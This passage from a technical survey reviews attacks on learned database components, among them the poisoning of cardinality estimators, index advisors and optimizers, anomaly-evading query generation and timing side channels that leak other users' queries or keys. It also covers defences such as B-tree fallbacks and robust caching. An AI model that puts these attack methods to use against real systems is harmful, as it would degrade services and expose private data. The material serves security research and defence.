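Secret hash functions may not be enough if the attacker can see many estimates. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ahmadian and Cohen (2024) queried a HyperLogLog sketch for the sizes of random subsets of a fixed collection of items. They scored each item using the estimates for the subsets that contained it, then built a new set from the highest- or lowest-scoring items. After about four queries per register, they could consistently make the sketch overestimate or underestimate the size of a set by 40 percent. The queries didn't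 depend on earlier answers, so an attacker might be able to do the same by watching normal use. They also prove that however a sketch with *k* registers calculates its estimate, some attack using roughly *k*² queries will succeed.

CountSketch, which finds the most frequent items in a stream, has a similar weakness. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) describes an attack that sends many inputs, each containing two about equally frequent items plus random noise. The noise determines which of the two items the sketch reports. The attacker then adds up the noise from all the inputs. Over 100 inputs, the small bias in favour of one item grows 100-fold while the combined noise grows only about tenfold, so the bias eventually determines the result. The attack works even if the sketch reports only the names of the frequent items, without their counts. *Tricking the Hashing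 Trick* (2022) proves that an attacker can construct a damaging input whatever correct method the sketch uses to calculate its answers.

A learned sketch adds a model that predicts which items will be frequent. In the usual design, those items get their own counters and the others share counters. An attacker could try to make the model predict that frequent items are rare, which would distort the counts of everything that shares their counters, or that rare items are frequent, which would waste the separate counters. These attacks would be in addition to those on the underlying sketch. Some of the benefit of learning may be available without a model. *Improved Frequency Estimation Algorithms with and without Predictions* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that uses no predictions but has a smaller proven error, in some settings, than an earlier learned sketch.

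## Misleading cardinality estimators, query optimizers and index advisors

A query optimizer uses estimated row counts to decide how to run a whole query, so a cardinality estimator's mistake can slow a database far more than a false positive in a Bloom filter, which causes one unnecessary read however wrong the classifier was. An attacker who can distort those counts, or what an optimizer or index advisor learns from past queries, may be able to make other people's queries many times slower.

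### How a wrong row count becomes a slow plan

Suppose a shop's database has tables of customers, orders and payments, and someone asks for the payments on last week's orders from one city. The optimizer's plan joins customers to orders first, then joins the result to the payments table, which has a million rows and no useful index.

It can do the second join in two ways. A nested loop takes each row from the first join and compares it with every payment. A hash join puts the rows from one side into a hash table and looks up each row from the other side, so it handles each row once. Hashing takes extra work, so in this example a hash join takes two units of work per row and a nested loop takes one unit per comparison.

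| Rows from the first join | Work for a nested loop | Work for a hash join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (estimated) | 1 million | 2 million |
| 50,000 (actual) | 50 billion | 2.1 million |

With an estimate of one row, the optimizer chooses the nested loop, which would save a million units of work if the estimate were right. The join then takes about 24,000 times as much work as a hash join. At 100 million units a second, the user waits more than eight minutes instead of 0.02 seconds.

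The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy is the q-error, the factor by which an estimate misses:

q-error = max(estimate, actual) / min(estimate, actual).

A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1, while the estimate above has a q-error of 50,000. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but their effects can be very different. If the estimator had predicted 50,000 rows and the join had returned one row, the q-error would still be 50,000, but the optimizer would have chosen the hash join and wasted only a million units.

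Many estimation errors do no harm because they don't change the plan. In this example, any estimate of three rows or more leads to the hash join. An attack can therefore increase the average q-error enormously but slow the database much less.

### Poisoning an estimator with true answers

*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups learned estimators by their training data. Query-driven estimators learn from past queries and the number of rows each returned. Data-driven estimators learn how values are distributed in the tables. Hybrid estimators combine queries with statistics about the data.

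*PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks query-driven cardinality estimators. These estimators keep training on newly executed queries, so anyone with permission to run queries can add to their training data. The attacker can't attach a false row count to a query, because the database counts the rows. The attack still works because training on correct row counts for unusual queries can make an estimator less accurate on ordinary ones.

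Suppose, for example, that a price column has 100 rows per dollar up to 10 dollars and one row per dollar above that. A simple estimator multiplies the width of the requested price range by a single learned rate. Users ask only about goods under 10 dollars, so the estimator learns a rate of 100 and its estimates are right. An attacker then sends an equal number of queries about goods over 10 dollars, for which the right rate is 1. If the update weights both groups equally and minimises the squared logarithm of the q-error, the rate falls to 10. For a five-dollar range below 10 dollars, the estimator now predicts 50 rows instead of the correct 500.

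A neural network can learn that the two price ranges differ, but it uses many of the same parameters for both. An update that fits the attacker's queries can therefore also change the estimates for other users' queries.

### How PACE imitates a hidden model

The PACE attacker doesn't know the estimator's type or parameters and can't directly read its training queries or the stored data. They know the schema, which lists the tables and columns, and can run counting queries to get true row counts. They can also use the EXPLAIN command, which shows a query's plan and estimated row count.

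EXPLAIN gives attackers a much more direct view of the model than they usually have of learned components, because the database displays the model's estimates on request. This makes the model much easier to copy.

The attack has four stages:

1. **Identify the type of model.** The attacker trains six neural networks of different types on random queries. They then compare each network's errors and speed with the target's on queries that vary in the number of columns and the width of the ranges. For example, a recurrent network, which processes its input one piece at a time, gets slower as a query involves more columns.
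2. **Train a substitute.** The attacker trains a network of the most similar type to match both the target's estimates and the true row counts. Training on the estimates alone would produce a substitute that imitates the target poorly on new queries.
3. **Train a query generator.** Another set of networks turns random numbers into queries. One network picks the tables to join, one picks the lower end of each range and one picks the width, so a range never ends before it begins. The attacker updates the substitute with a batch of these queries, measures how much its estimates on a test workload have worsened, and adjusts the generator to make them worse still.
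4. **Run the queries.** The real estimator updates itself with them and their true row counts.

The third stage is the two-level problem from the attacks on support vector machines and linear regression, with a neural network as the victim. Every step from the random numbers to the final error is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate which way to adjust the generator. Zhang and colleagues also found a way to avoid unnecessary updates, which made training 9.7 times faster than in a basic version. The real estimator keeps changing, so an attack that takes too long to prepare may be out of date.

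Unusual poison queries would be easy to detect, so PACE trains the generator against an anomaly detector. The detector is a network that learns to compress historical queries and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar queries badly, so a large error marks a query as abnormal. Training adjusts the generator to produce fewer such queries. Zhang and colleagues report that this made the poison queries 72 percent more normal, measured by how closely their distribution matched that of the historical queries.

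### How much damage PACE did, and to whom

According to Zhang and colleagues, PACE increased estimation errors 178-fold and made the database ten times slower. In their introductory example, the average q-error on a fixed set of queries rises about 240-fold, from 11.1 to 2,658, but the total running time rises only 4.3-fold, from 560 to 2,412 seconds.

Two parts of the attack seem to require more than knowledge of the schema. The anomaly detector is trained on historical queries, although the threat model assumes the attacker can't see the estimator's training queries. The attacker also needs a test workload that resembles the queries they want to slow down. Someone who uses the same application as the victims could probably guess at both, but the poisoning queries would then look normal only in comparison with the guessed historical queries, not necessarily the real ones.

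Zhang and colleagues describe two possible attackers. One is an employee who has been given notice of dismissal and can read data but not delete it. This attacker is plausible because the employee's queries would train the same model as everyone else's. The other is a cloud company that rents a database from a competitor to ruin the competitor's reputation. That would work only if the competitor trained one estimator on several customers' queries.

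The paper names Microsoft's SCOPE, Amazon Redshift's AutoWLM and Huawei's GaussDB as commercial systems that already use query-driven models. This list overstates the number of real targets, since AutoWLM schedules queries and only Microsoft employees use SCOPE.

### Changing the data after the model has learned it

PACE gives a model bad training queries, so it has little effect on data-driven estimators, which don't learn from queries. Li and colleagues therefore attack these estimators by changing the data so that an existing model becomes out of date in the most damaging way possible.

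Li and colleagues observe that learned estimators are extremely accurate on the data they were trained on, and many have a q-error close to 1 on more than 90 percent of queries. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which estimator a database uses, since any good one will return roughly the true row count from the time of training. They use a perfect estimator for the old data as the substitute model and look for the changes to the data that move the new row counts furthest from the old ones.

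In their simplest example, no row in a table has the identifier 2 when the estimator is trained, so every good estimator will predict zero rows for queries about identifier 2. If someone then inserts one such row and it matches many rows in another table, a join between the two will return many rows, but the optimizer still expects none and chooses a nested loop. One new row is too small a change to trigger retraining. On one query from the Join Order Benchmark, a standard set of queries about films, switching from a hash join to a nested loop added about 92,000 seconds, or more than 25 hours.

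To choose larger sets of changes, Li and colleagues give each row a weight for each query, equal to the number of result rows it contributes to. The weights in a table add up to the query's row count. Suppose a query returns 1,000 rows, and ten rows of one table each contribute to 100 of them. The next table shows what happens if some of the ten are added only after training.

| Rows that arrived after training | Estimate | Q-error |
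|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 500 | 2 |
| 9 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 (counted as 1) | 1,000 |

Each additional row does more damage than the one before, and the last does by far the most. An attacker who can change only a limited number of rows should therefore completely ruin the estimates for some queries before starting on others. Random changes rarely ruin an estimate completely, which may explain why earlier studies found that outdated estimators still worked well after more than 30 percent of the data had changed.

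In a real database, one row can contribute to many queries, so the attacker has to consider all of them together. Li and colleagues prove that finding the most damaging set of changes is NP-hard even if only deletions are allowed, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They give a faster algorithm that always achieves at least a fraction 1 − κ of the maximum damage. In problems of this type, κ usually measures how strongly the effects of separate changes reinforce one another. When the effects reinforce one another as strongly as in the example above, κ approaches 1 and the guaranteed fraction approaches zero.

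In tests on the film database and STATS-CEB, a benchmark built on data from a question-and-answer website, Li and colleagues changed 0.8 percent of the rows that the estimators had learned from. The 90th-percentile q-error, which the worst tenth of queries exceed, rose a thousandfold, and total processing time rose by a factor of up to 20.

### What the data attack requires

Li and colleagues call their attack black-box, but the term applies only to the estimator. To calculate the weights, the attacker needs access to the stored data and to the queries it aims to slow, which is more access than the PACE attacker has. In that respect, the attack is closer to white-box poisoning of an index.

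The attacker must also be able to change the right rows and finish before the model is next retrained. In a table of 10 million rows, changing 0.8 percent requires 80,000 changes.

Many databases also enforce foreign keys, which let a row refer only to a row that already exists. An order can't refer to customer 2 until that customer is in the database, so a newly inserted customer has no orders, and the single-row attack fails on that join. Someone with permission to edit rows could get around this by changing a value that queries filter on, such as the city of a customer with thousands of orders.

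Li and colleagues call their adversary "virtual" because they use it to find out how badly an outdated estimator could fail. The result is most useful as a stress test. It shows that an operator can't judge whether an estimator needs retraining just by counting changed rows.

Conventional estimators have the same weakness. PostgreSQL, for example, normally refreshes a table's statistics only after about 10 percent of its rows have changed, so it might not refresh them after a change of 0.8 percent either. Its histograms are less accurate, which makes their errors harder to predict from the old data, but like a learned model, they would not reflect the new rows.

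### Trapping an index advisor

A bad index can slow every query that needed a better one until someone replaces it, whereas an estimator affects one query at a time. *Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies advisors that keep learning from new workloads. Its testing framework, PIPA, treats the advisor as a black box and uses no private user data.

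PIPA first sends the advisor a series of workloads and uses its recommendations to estimate how it ranks the possible indexes. It then adds queries to the workload that make the top-ranked indexes seem less useful and the mid-ranked ones seem more useful. When the advisor updates itself, it learns to recommend the mid-ranked indexes instead.

Both stages need queries that particular indexes would speed up. Zheng and colleagues adapted BART, a text-generating network, into IABART, which generates such a query for a given set of indexes.

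Zheng and colleagues found that an advisor can keep making a poor choice even after it is fine-tuned on clean queries to undo the attack. The following invented example shows why. An advisor has room for one index on a table of orders and keeps a score for each option.

| Column to index | Real saving on users' queries | Advisor's score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 80 percent | 10 percent |
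| Order date | 40 percent | 45 percent |
| Status | 5 percent | 5 percent |

During fine-tuning, the advisor tries the index on order date and measures a saving of 40 percent, slightly less than predicted but far above the 10 percent recorded for the customer index. The advisor therefore keeps choosing order date and never corrects the low score for the customer index. This is a local optimum, a choice that looks better than the alternatives the advisor considers, though a better one exists.

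The trap works only if the attacker promotes a reasonably good index. If the attacker had made the status index look best, the advisor would have measured a saving of only 5 percent, lowered the score and tried another index. An advisor that regularly tested low-scoring options would also escape eventually, but it would make some bad recommendations along the way.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from tests on several benchmarks that existing learned index advisors are not robust to even a small amount of injected workload. Advisors that don't use learning can also make poor recommendations for a manipulated workload, but if they compute each recommendation from scratch, the harm ends when the attacker's queries drop out of the workload. A learned advisor can retain the effect in its parameters after those queries are gone.

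The attacker also has to see the advisor's recommendations, which normally go to an administrator. An ordinary user might have to guess which indexes exist from which queries run fast. PIPA is therefore a realistic test of how a poisoned advisor behaves, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user could poison one.

### Flooding an optimizer that measures its own results

A learned optimizer such as Bao trains on the running times of past queries, so other users may be able to infer what those queries were or poison the optimizer.

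Schuster and colleagues point out that research on poisoning systems that learn by trial and error typically assumes the attacker can set the reward. For a query optimizer, the reward is the running time, which a database user can't falsify. If a user submits a query that runs quickly under a good plan, the optimizer correctly learns that the plan was good for that query.

The user can, however, decide which queries the optimizer sees most often. Suppose the optimizer trains on the latest 2,000 queries, and ordinary users send 200 different kinds, giving about ten examples of each. An attacker then repeats one quick query until it makes up 1,900 of the 2,000. Only 100 examples are left for the other 200 kinds, so at least half of those kinds have none. The recorded times are all accurate, but the optimizer now has little evidence about other users' queries.

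This attack works best with quick queries, because each query adds one training example. In the time it takes to run one ten-minute query, an attacker could run 60,000 queries that each take a hundredth of a second. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no unusual permissions.

An attacker may also be able to distort the measurements indirectly, by running heavy queries at the same time as a victim's query so that a good plan appears slow. Schuster and colleagues class interference with the measured reward as tampering. The extra load would change which plan the optimizer prefers only if it coincided with good plans more often than with bad ones, because slowing all plans equally would leave their ranking much the same.

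Schuster and colleagues identified poisoning as a risk for learned optimizers by analysis, but their experiment on Bao was a timing attack, and flooding has not been shown to slow Bao by any particular amount. They also say that attackers with limited control over inputs and rewards are under-studied.

### Which attacks depend on neural networks

PACE, as designed, works only on neural networks because it follows the gradient from the estimator's error back to the attacker's queries, and estimators built from decision trees have no useful gradient. An attacker could still generate queries against a neural substitute and hope that they also mislead the trees. Non-neural estimators can have the same weakness, since the single-rate price estimator failed in the same way.

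The attack by Li and colleagues doesn't depend on the type of model. Even a table listing the exact answer to every possible query would give wrong answers once the data changed, and making an estimator more accurate on its training data only makes its later errors easier to predict. Flooding an optimizer and trapping an advisor don't require a neural network either, only a system that learns from whichever queries it receives and acts on what it learns.

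Replacing a neural estimator with a simpler model might stop PACE in its current form, but it would not fix outdated training data. For that problem, *Updateable Data-Driven Cardinality Estimator with Bounded Q-error* (2024) proposes an estimator that accepts updates and bounds its error. The bound would reduce the damage from the data attack if it also holds for changes chosen by an adversary. Pessimistic estimators give an upper bound on the real row count (*Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation*, 2024), which rules out the underestimates that lead an optimizer to choose a slow nested loop.

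Work on advisors has progressed less. In a citation list covering four leading database conferences, only two papers, both from 2026 and both about learned indexes, cite Zheng and colleagues.

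## What query times reveal about other users' data

A learned query optimizer that trains on all users' queries may also reveal what those queries were. If an optimizer such as Bao chooses a different plan for a query after someone has run it, anyone who times that query can look for a change in its running time.

Access control doesn't prevent this, because it governs which rows a user may read, and the attacker reads only permitted rows. Suppose a hospital lets all its researchers query the same tables but keeps their query histories private. One researcher wants to know whether a colleague has started studying a particular drug. The researcher can't see the colleague's history but can run a query about the drug, and its running time may depend on whether the colleague ran the same query first.

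### Caches and branch predictors

Processors had this problem long before databases contained models. A processor's cache keeps copies of recently used memory, because main memory is much slower. Programs on the same machine often share a cache, even though the operating system stops them from reading one another's memory. An attack called prime and probe uses the cache to get around that barrier:

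1. The attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data.
2. It waits while the victim's program runs.
3. It reads its own data again and times each read.

A slow read suggests that the victim used memory assigned to the same part of the cache, which pushed the attacker's data out. If the memory an encryption program uses depends on its secret key, these timings can reveal parts of the key, even though the attacker never reads the victim's data.

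A branch predictor is closer to a learned component, because it uses a program's recent choices to guess which of two paths the program will take next. The processor starts work on the guessed path early, and a wrong guess causes a delay. If an attacker's program shares the predictor's records with a victim's program, the attacker can run choices that use the same records and infer from the delays which path the victim's program took. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, combined a timing attack with what would be called poisoning in a learned component. They trained the predictor to guess wrongly in the victim's program, so that the processor briefly worked with secret data it should not have touched, and the attacker then recovered the data by timing the cache.

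*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites attacks in which one virtual machine recovers sensitive data from another on the same computer by monitoring the processor's cache. It also describes a newer version of the problem in language-model services, some of which save the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. A reply that starts quickly therefore suggests that somebody has already sent that text, and researchers have used these differences in response time to reconstruct users' prompts.

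One person's contribution is usually harder to detect in a model than in a cache, because a model blends many users' contributions into a few parameters, whereas a cache holds exact copies of particular items.

### Testing whether somebody ran a query

Schuster and colleagues tested whether a user of Bao could detect another user's query. Before Bao has run a query, it has to estimate from other queries which optimizer setting to use. After Bao runs the query and retrains, it has a measured time for at least one setting, which may change its choice.

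The attacker knows the stored data and can use a copy of it to measure offline how long the target query takes under each setting, and how often Bao chooses each setting with and without the query in its training set. They then run the query on the real database, infer the setting from the running time, and judge whether Bao had trained on the query.

Here is an invented example with two settings.

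| | Bao chooses setting A (2 seconds) | Bao chooses setting B (9 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody ran the query before | 80 percent of the time | 20 percent |
| Nobody ran it before | 30 percent of the time | 70 percent |

If the query takes about two seconds, Bao probably chose setting A, which is evidence that somebody ran the query before. If the attacker previously thought there was a 50 percent chance that somebody had run it, that probability rises to 73 percent.

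In the experiment, Schuster and colleagues trained Bao on 100 queries, attacked 167 target queries and repeated the test 50 times. They measured precision, the share of the attacker's "yes" verdicts that were correct, and recall, the share of previously run queries that the attacker detected. The results varied between groups of queries, and where precision was high, recall was low. An attacker could therefore be fairly sure of a "yes" for some queries, but would miss most of the times someone had run them, and so could conclude very little from a "no".

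Low recall is to be expected given how Bao works. Many queries have one setting that is clearly best, and Bao may choose it whether or not it has trained on that query. In that case, the running time doesn't reveal whether the query was in the training data. The attack also fails if two settings lead to the same plan, or to plans that take about the same time.

High precision in an experiment may not carry over to real use, because precision depends on what share of the tested queries had actually been run. In the example above, if an unusual query had a 1 percent chance of having been run, a two-second reply raises that chance to only 2.6 percent. When an attacker tests hundreds of unlikely queries, most of the positive results will be false alarms, unless Bao almost never chooses the telltale setting for a query it hasn't trained on.

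The small training set probably helped the attacker as well. Each query was 1 percent of what Bao learned from, and one query among several thousand would normally have less influence. A busy database would also receive many similar queries. If a colleague had asked about the same drug in a different year, Bao might make the same choice as if they had run the exact query the attacker was testing for. The attacker would then get the year wrong but still learn that the colleague had asked about the drug.

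The attacker also can't keep repeating the test. Running the target query adds it to Bao's history, so after the next retraining the attacker may detect only their own query. They have to finish measuring before then, or wait until their query is too old for Bao to train on, by which time the victim's query may be too old as well.

Timing reveals much more if the system keeps an exact record. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines a defence for image classifiers that stores every user's submissions and rejects any image too similar to an earlier one. This is meant to stop attackers from making small changes to an image until the classifier errs. But a user can upload a picture and learn from the rejection that somebody else had already submitted it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this test was right every time. Keeping a separate record for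 each user would stop the leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by spreading their attempts over several accounts.

### What the height of an index reveals

The experiment on the PGM-index concerned stored keys instead of past queries. Schuster and colleagues built indexes from two sets of keys that had the same size but different distributions. The attacker could look up only its own keys in the index, and tried to tell from the lookup times which distribution the other users' keys followed.

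The table gives the results with ε = 128, when the researchers rebuilt the index between queries.

| Index | Lookup time with one distribution | Lookup time with the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-index | 270.8 nanoseconds | 219.0 nanoseconds | 51.8 nanoseconds |
| B-tree | 185.2 nanoseconds | 185.5 nanoseconds | 0.3 nanoseconds |

The attacker's lookups in the PGM-index took 24 percent longer with one distribution than with the other. In the B-tree the difference was negligible.

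The gap comes from the height of the index. Irregular keys need more line segments, and if one segment on the level above can't cover them all, the PGM-index needs another level. Every lookup then requires one more prediction and one more search among about 2ε segments. With ε = 128, that search takes about eight comparisons and may have to wait for data from outside the fastest cache. A B-tree's shape doesn't depend on how far apart the keys are, so two key sets of the same size produce trees of about the same height.

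Height is a very coarse signal, though. Suppose an index holds a million keys and uses ε = 128 on every level. It needs at most about 3,900 segments at the bottom, 16 on the next level and one above that, so it has one, two or three levels. An index with two bottom segments has the same height as one with 250, although the second set of keys is far less regular. Every lookup also passes through all the levels, whichever key the attacker chooses, so the height can't reveal where in the range the other users' keys lie.

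*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) measures a leak by the largest factor by which an observation can increase an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. If the observation has only three possible values, that factor can't exceed three, whatever the secret is. So an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing another user's key would have at most a three-in-a-million chance after learning the height.

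This limit applies only to the index's height. Lookup times also depend on how well the segments fit in the processor's cache, so they may reveal a little more about how many segments there are. An attacker who can insert keys might learn more by adding poison keys until a rebuilt index gains a level, then working out how close the index had been to needing that level. Nobody has reported testing this.

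The experiment shows that an attacker can tell two chosen distributions apart, but not that an attacker can recover individual keys or reconstruct an unknown distribution when there are thousands of possibilities. A timing attack like this one could therefore do little to help the poisoning attacks that need an estimate of the stored keys. An attacker might learn from it that the keys are fairly regular, which would at least suggest that a PGM-index was worth poisoning.

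### How many measurements the attacker needs

The PGM attacker has to average many lookups to detect a difference of 52 nanoseconds, whereas the Bao attacker may be looking for a difference of seconds, which is easy to see in a single reply.

The number of lookups needed depends on the noise. If individual timings have a standard deviation of one microsecond, the average of *n* timings has a standard deviation of one microsecond divided by √*n*. To be reasonably sure whether the true time is closer to 219.0 or 270.8 nanoseconds, the attacker needs to reduce this to about 13 nanoseconds, which takes around 6,000 lookups. If the standard deviation were 100 microseconds, as it might be over a network, the attacker would need 10,000 times as many, or about 60 million. The attacker would also have to know the two expected times in advance for that machine and index size.

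Rebuilding the index between queries may have made the timing gap larger than it would be in normal use, where an ordinary user can't trigger a rebuild before each lookup. When many people use an index, its upper levels tend to stay in the processor's cache, so passing through an extra level takes less time.

Database timing attacks can work despite noise and distance. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes an attack on PostgreSQL with ordinary indexes. Up to 96 simulated doctors queried the same medical database at the same time as the attacker, which made the attacker's measurements less accurate, but sending more queries made up for this. More queries also made up for the lost accuracy when the attacker was in Salt Lake City and the database was in South Carolina.

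### Leaks from conventional databases

That attack exploits row-level security, a feature that hides some rows of a table from some users. PostgreSQL may find the rows that match a query first and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. A query that matches a hidden row then returns the same empty result as one that matches nothing, but takes a different amount of time. The attacker can use this difference to test whether any hidden value falls in a given range, then keep halving the range. Thirty tests are enough to identify one of a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers. If each test is 99.9 percent reliable, the attacker gets the whole number right about 97 percent of the time.

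This discloses far more than either experiment on learned components did, and no model is involved. *Prefix Siphoning* (2023) exploits a similar weakness in another conventional design, the range filter, which resembles a Bloom filter but can also test whether a database holds any key within a range. To save space, some range filters store only the first part of each key. If a request for an absent key is slow, the filter has probably let it through because the key shares its first part with a stored key, and the attacker can then search for the rest of the stored key. The attack succeeds even on uniformly random keys, where knowing the distribution would not help. Switching the filter off is impractical because the database would then handle far fewer requests and read much more from storage.

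The flat B-tree times in the PGM experiment are for lookups only, and insertion times can still reveal information about other users' data. An insertion into a B-tree takes longer when it splits a full leaf, and whether a leaf is full depends on how many keys other users have stored nearby. *Prefix Siphoning* cites an earlier attack by Futoransky and colleagues, who extracted private keys from a MySQL database by timing insertions of data they had chosen.

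Some leaks come from the operating system beneath the database. Linux keeps recently read parts of files in memory, in the page cache. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes an attack that runs in a separate container or virtual machine and uses timing to detect what this cache holds. The attack could identify several actions by users and administrators of a WordPress website that used a MySQL database, though only in broad terms.

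An operator who replaced a learned index with a B-tree would therefore close one channel but leave others open. The B-tree would still be the better choice if the key distribution was sensitive and users could only do lookups, which is the case Schuster and colleagues tested.

### Later research

Researchers have followed up the attacks on speed and memory much more than the timing attacks. Sato and colleagues' 2026 paper on poisoning linear regression briefly reviews other attacks on learned indexes and cites only Schuster and colleagues for timing leaks. It also lists one side-channel attack on learned Bloom filters. In 2025, Tirmazi knew of no work that analysed the privacy of those filters.

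*Differentially Private Learned Indexes* (2024) addresses a related problem in encrypted databases, where an index can leak exact information about the distribution of the data. Its method adds random noise to the positions the index returns. It covers what someone could learn from the index's accesses to encrypted records, not from one customer's lookup times. No published study appears to have repeated the Bao or PGM experiment on a database in commercial use, or to have recovered another user's individual key from a learned index by timing alone.

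## Worst-case bounds and fallback structures as defences

An operator can avoid most attacks on learned indexes by using a B-tree instead, but gives up any speed or memory advantage the model had. Designers who want to keep the model can try to limit the harm a wrong prediction does, usually by pairing the model with something slower or larger that works on any data, such as a binary search, a B-tree or a conventional caching rule.

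### Limiting the search

Suppose an index holds a million sorted keys and stores its model's largest error. The database then has to search only the positions within that distance of the predicted position. The table gives the maximum number of comparisons a lookup can need.

| Where the database searches | Positions | Binary search | Linear search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 positions of the prediction | 201 | 8 | 201 |
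| Within 100,000 positions | 200,001 | 18 | 200,001 |
| The whole array | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

An attacker who raises the largest error from 100 to 100,000 makes a linear search about 1,000 times longer but adds only ten comparisons to a binary search. No attack on this model could add more than 12 comparisons to a binary search, because the database can always ignore the prediction and search the whole array. Linear search is safe only if something else keeps the errors small.

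Twenty comparisons can still be slow. Kraska and colleagues found that a binary search of their whole array of 200 million web-log entries took about 900 nanoseconds, three times as long as a B-tree traversal. A B-tree's top nodes stay in the processor's cache, while a binary search jumps around the array and often waits for main memory. Binary search therefore puts a firm limit on the damage, but a poisoned index that relies on it could be much slower than a B-tree.

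### Replacing bad models with B-trees

The hybrid index that Kraska and colleagues proposed would limit the worst case to roughly that of a B-tree. The program that builds the index trains an RMI, then finds each lower model's largest error over its keys. If that error exceeds a threshold, the program replaces the model with a B-tree over the same keys. In the worst case, every lower model is replaced and the index is almost entirely a B-tree, though each lookup must also run the top model.

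"The Case for Learned Index Structures" tested hybrid indexes on 10 million document identifiers from a Google web index. These keys are strings, which take longer to compare than integers, so a more accurate prediction saves more time.

| Index | Size in megabytes | Nanoseconds per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| RMI without a fallback | 1.22 | 1,605 |
| Hybrid, threshold of 128 positions | 1.67 | 1,397 |
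| Hybrid, threshold of 64 positions | 2.50 | 1,220 |
| B-tree, 128 keys per node | 3.28 | 1,288 |
| B-tree, 32 keys per node | 13.11 | 1,247 |
| RMI without a fallback, better search | 1.22 | 1,155 |

With the stricter threshold, the fallback cut lookup time by 24 percent but doubled the size of the index. The RMI in the last row did better still without any B-trees. Its search starts from three positions, the predicted one and one on each side, so that the processor can fetch all three together.

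This test did not include an attack, and the poisoning experiments on RMIs described earlier did not use a hybrid. With a fallback, an attack would probably increase the index's size instead of its lookup time. An attacker who pushes a lower model's error past the threshold makes the builder replace a small model with a tree, much as poisoning a PGM-index makes it add segments. One badly predicted key is enough to trigger the replacement, and the tree then covers all of that model's keys, about 1,000 in this test. However, the whole index can't become much larger than a B-tree.

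A fallback also protects individual lookups better than it protects the server. At the speeds Kraska and colleagues measured on the map longitudes, one processor core could handle about 10 million lookups a second with the RMI but fewer than 4 million with the B-tree. Suppose an operator sends each core 8 million lookups a second. If poisoning then causes the index to replace most of its models with B-trees, requests arrive faster than the server can answer them, and the queue keeps growing even though every lookup, once started, finishes within its guaranteed time. The operator could avoid this by buying enough machines to handle the load at the B-tree's speed, but that would remove much of the reason for using a learned index.

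### Consistency and robustness

Theorists who study algorithms with predictions describe this trade-off with two numbers, consistency and robustness. Both are ratios of an algorithm's cost to the lowest possible cost for the same sequence of requests. Consistency is the ratio when the predictions are perfect, and robustness is the highest ratio that any predictions, however wrong, can cause. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) credits Purohit and colleagues with introducing the terms in this setting and notes that their exact definitions vary between papers. Robustness matters more for security because an attacker who can poison a model may be able to make its predictions almost arbitrary.

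The standard example is caching. A cache keeps *k* pages of data in fast memory. When a program requests a page that isn't there (a miss), the system fetches it from slower storage and evicts another page to make room. In *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (2018), Lykouris and Vassilvitskii studied a cache with a model that predicts, each time a program requests a page, when it will next request that page.

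With perfect predictions, the best policy is to evict the page whose next request is furthest away. An algorithm that always follows the predictions therefore has a consistency of 1, the best possible. But its robustness is unbounded, because bad predictions can make it arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Suppose a cache with room for two pages holds A and B, and the requests that follow are C, B, C, B and so on. If the model keeps predicting that A is about to be needed, the algorithm never evicts A. B and C keep replacing each other in the other slot, and every request is a miss. Evicting A at the start would have caused only one miss, so after a million requests the algorithm has had a million times as many misses as necessary.

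Marker, a classic caching algorithm that uses no predictions, does have a limit. It marks each page that the program requests, and on a miss it evicts a random unmarked page. When every page in the cache is marked and the program requests a page outside it, Marker clears all the marks and starts a new phase. Each phase involves only *k* different pages, where *k* is the number the cache holds, so Marker can't miss more than *k* times in it. Any algorithm has to miss about once per phase, because the phase and the first request after it involve *k* + 1 different pages. So even with the unluckiest evictions, Marker misses only about *k* times as often as necessary. Evicting at random lowers this limit to about 2 ln *k* times on average, or about 15 for a cache of 1,000 pages.

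Lykouris and Vassilvitskii adapted Marker to use predictions when choosing which unmarked page to evict. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* reports that the resulting algorithm has the best possible consistency and robustness, up to constant factors.

The marks can cause extra cache misses when the predictions are right. Suppose a cache of three pages holds A, B and C, and a new phase begins with requests for D, E, A and B. The program will never need C, D or E again.

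| Request | Best possible choice | Marker with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| D | Miss, evicts C | Miss, evicts C |
| E | Miss, evicts D | Miss, evicts B because D has a mark |
| A | Hit | Hit |
| B | Hit | Miss |

Marker misses three times here, while the best choice misses twice. The mark on D would have protected it if the prediction had been bad, but here it stopped a good prediction from removing D. Later research tries to avoid this problem. For example, *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (2025) aims to make caching robust while keeping the best possible performance when predictions are perfect.

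These guarantees are weaker against an attacker who can measure response times. The figure of 15 assumes that the requests don't depend on Marker's random choices. Such an attacker could work out which pages are in the cache and keep requesting one that isn't, which would bring the ratio back up towards *k*. Robustness also doesn't help with requests that no algorithm could have handled well. An attacker who never requests the same page twice causes a miss on every request, whatever the cache does.

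An index that uses exponential search has a similar trade-off. With a million keys, a perfect prediction needs about one comparison and the worst prediction about 40, twice as many as a binary search of the whole array. A designer could reduce the worst case to about 27 by switching to binary search if the key isn't within 32 positions of the prediction. But correcting an error of 200 positions would then also take about 27 comparisons, instead of about 16.

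### Estimates that can't be too low

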